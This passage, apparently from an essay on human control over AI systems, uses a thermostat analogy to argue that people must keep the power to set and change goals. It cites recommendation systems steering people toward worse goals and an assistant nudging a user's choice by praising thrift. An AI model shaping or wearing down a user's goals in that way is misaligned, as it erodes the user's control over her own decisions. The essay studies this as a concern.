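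They distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve it. The system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, much like a feedback controller, and enough different responses to deal with whatever disturbs it. In the cold room, the woman sets the temperature and mostly relies on the thermostat to reach it. She also has to be able to change the goal. If she could never move the dial from 20, the room would stay warm but she would have lost some control over it.

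On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give examples such as recommendation systems that steer people towards worse goals, and assistants that lead companies to overestimate what they can achieve. A person may lose part of her ability to decide what to ask for even if she gets everything she asks for.

Taylor's argument from practice covered only the builder's goals. Concern for people's agency is a reason to represent at least the fact that the user sets goals. An assistant can leave the woman's preferred temperature blank until she fills it in. But to protect her control over the heating, it has to treat the number as hers to choose and to change later, for example if the gas bill is too high.

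It also matters why she chose 18 degrees. An assistant that only follows instructions has done its job perfectly even if she asks for 18 degrees because it praised thrift to her. One that represents her as the person who sets the goal could at least detect that it had helped to set this one. But to judge whether it had advised her or worn her down, it would need a partial model of how she makes decisions, which its builder had hoped to leave out.
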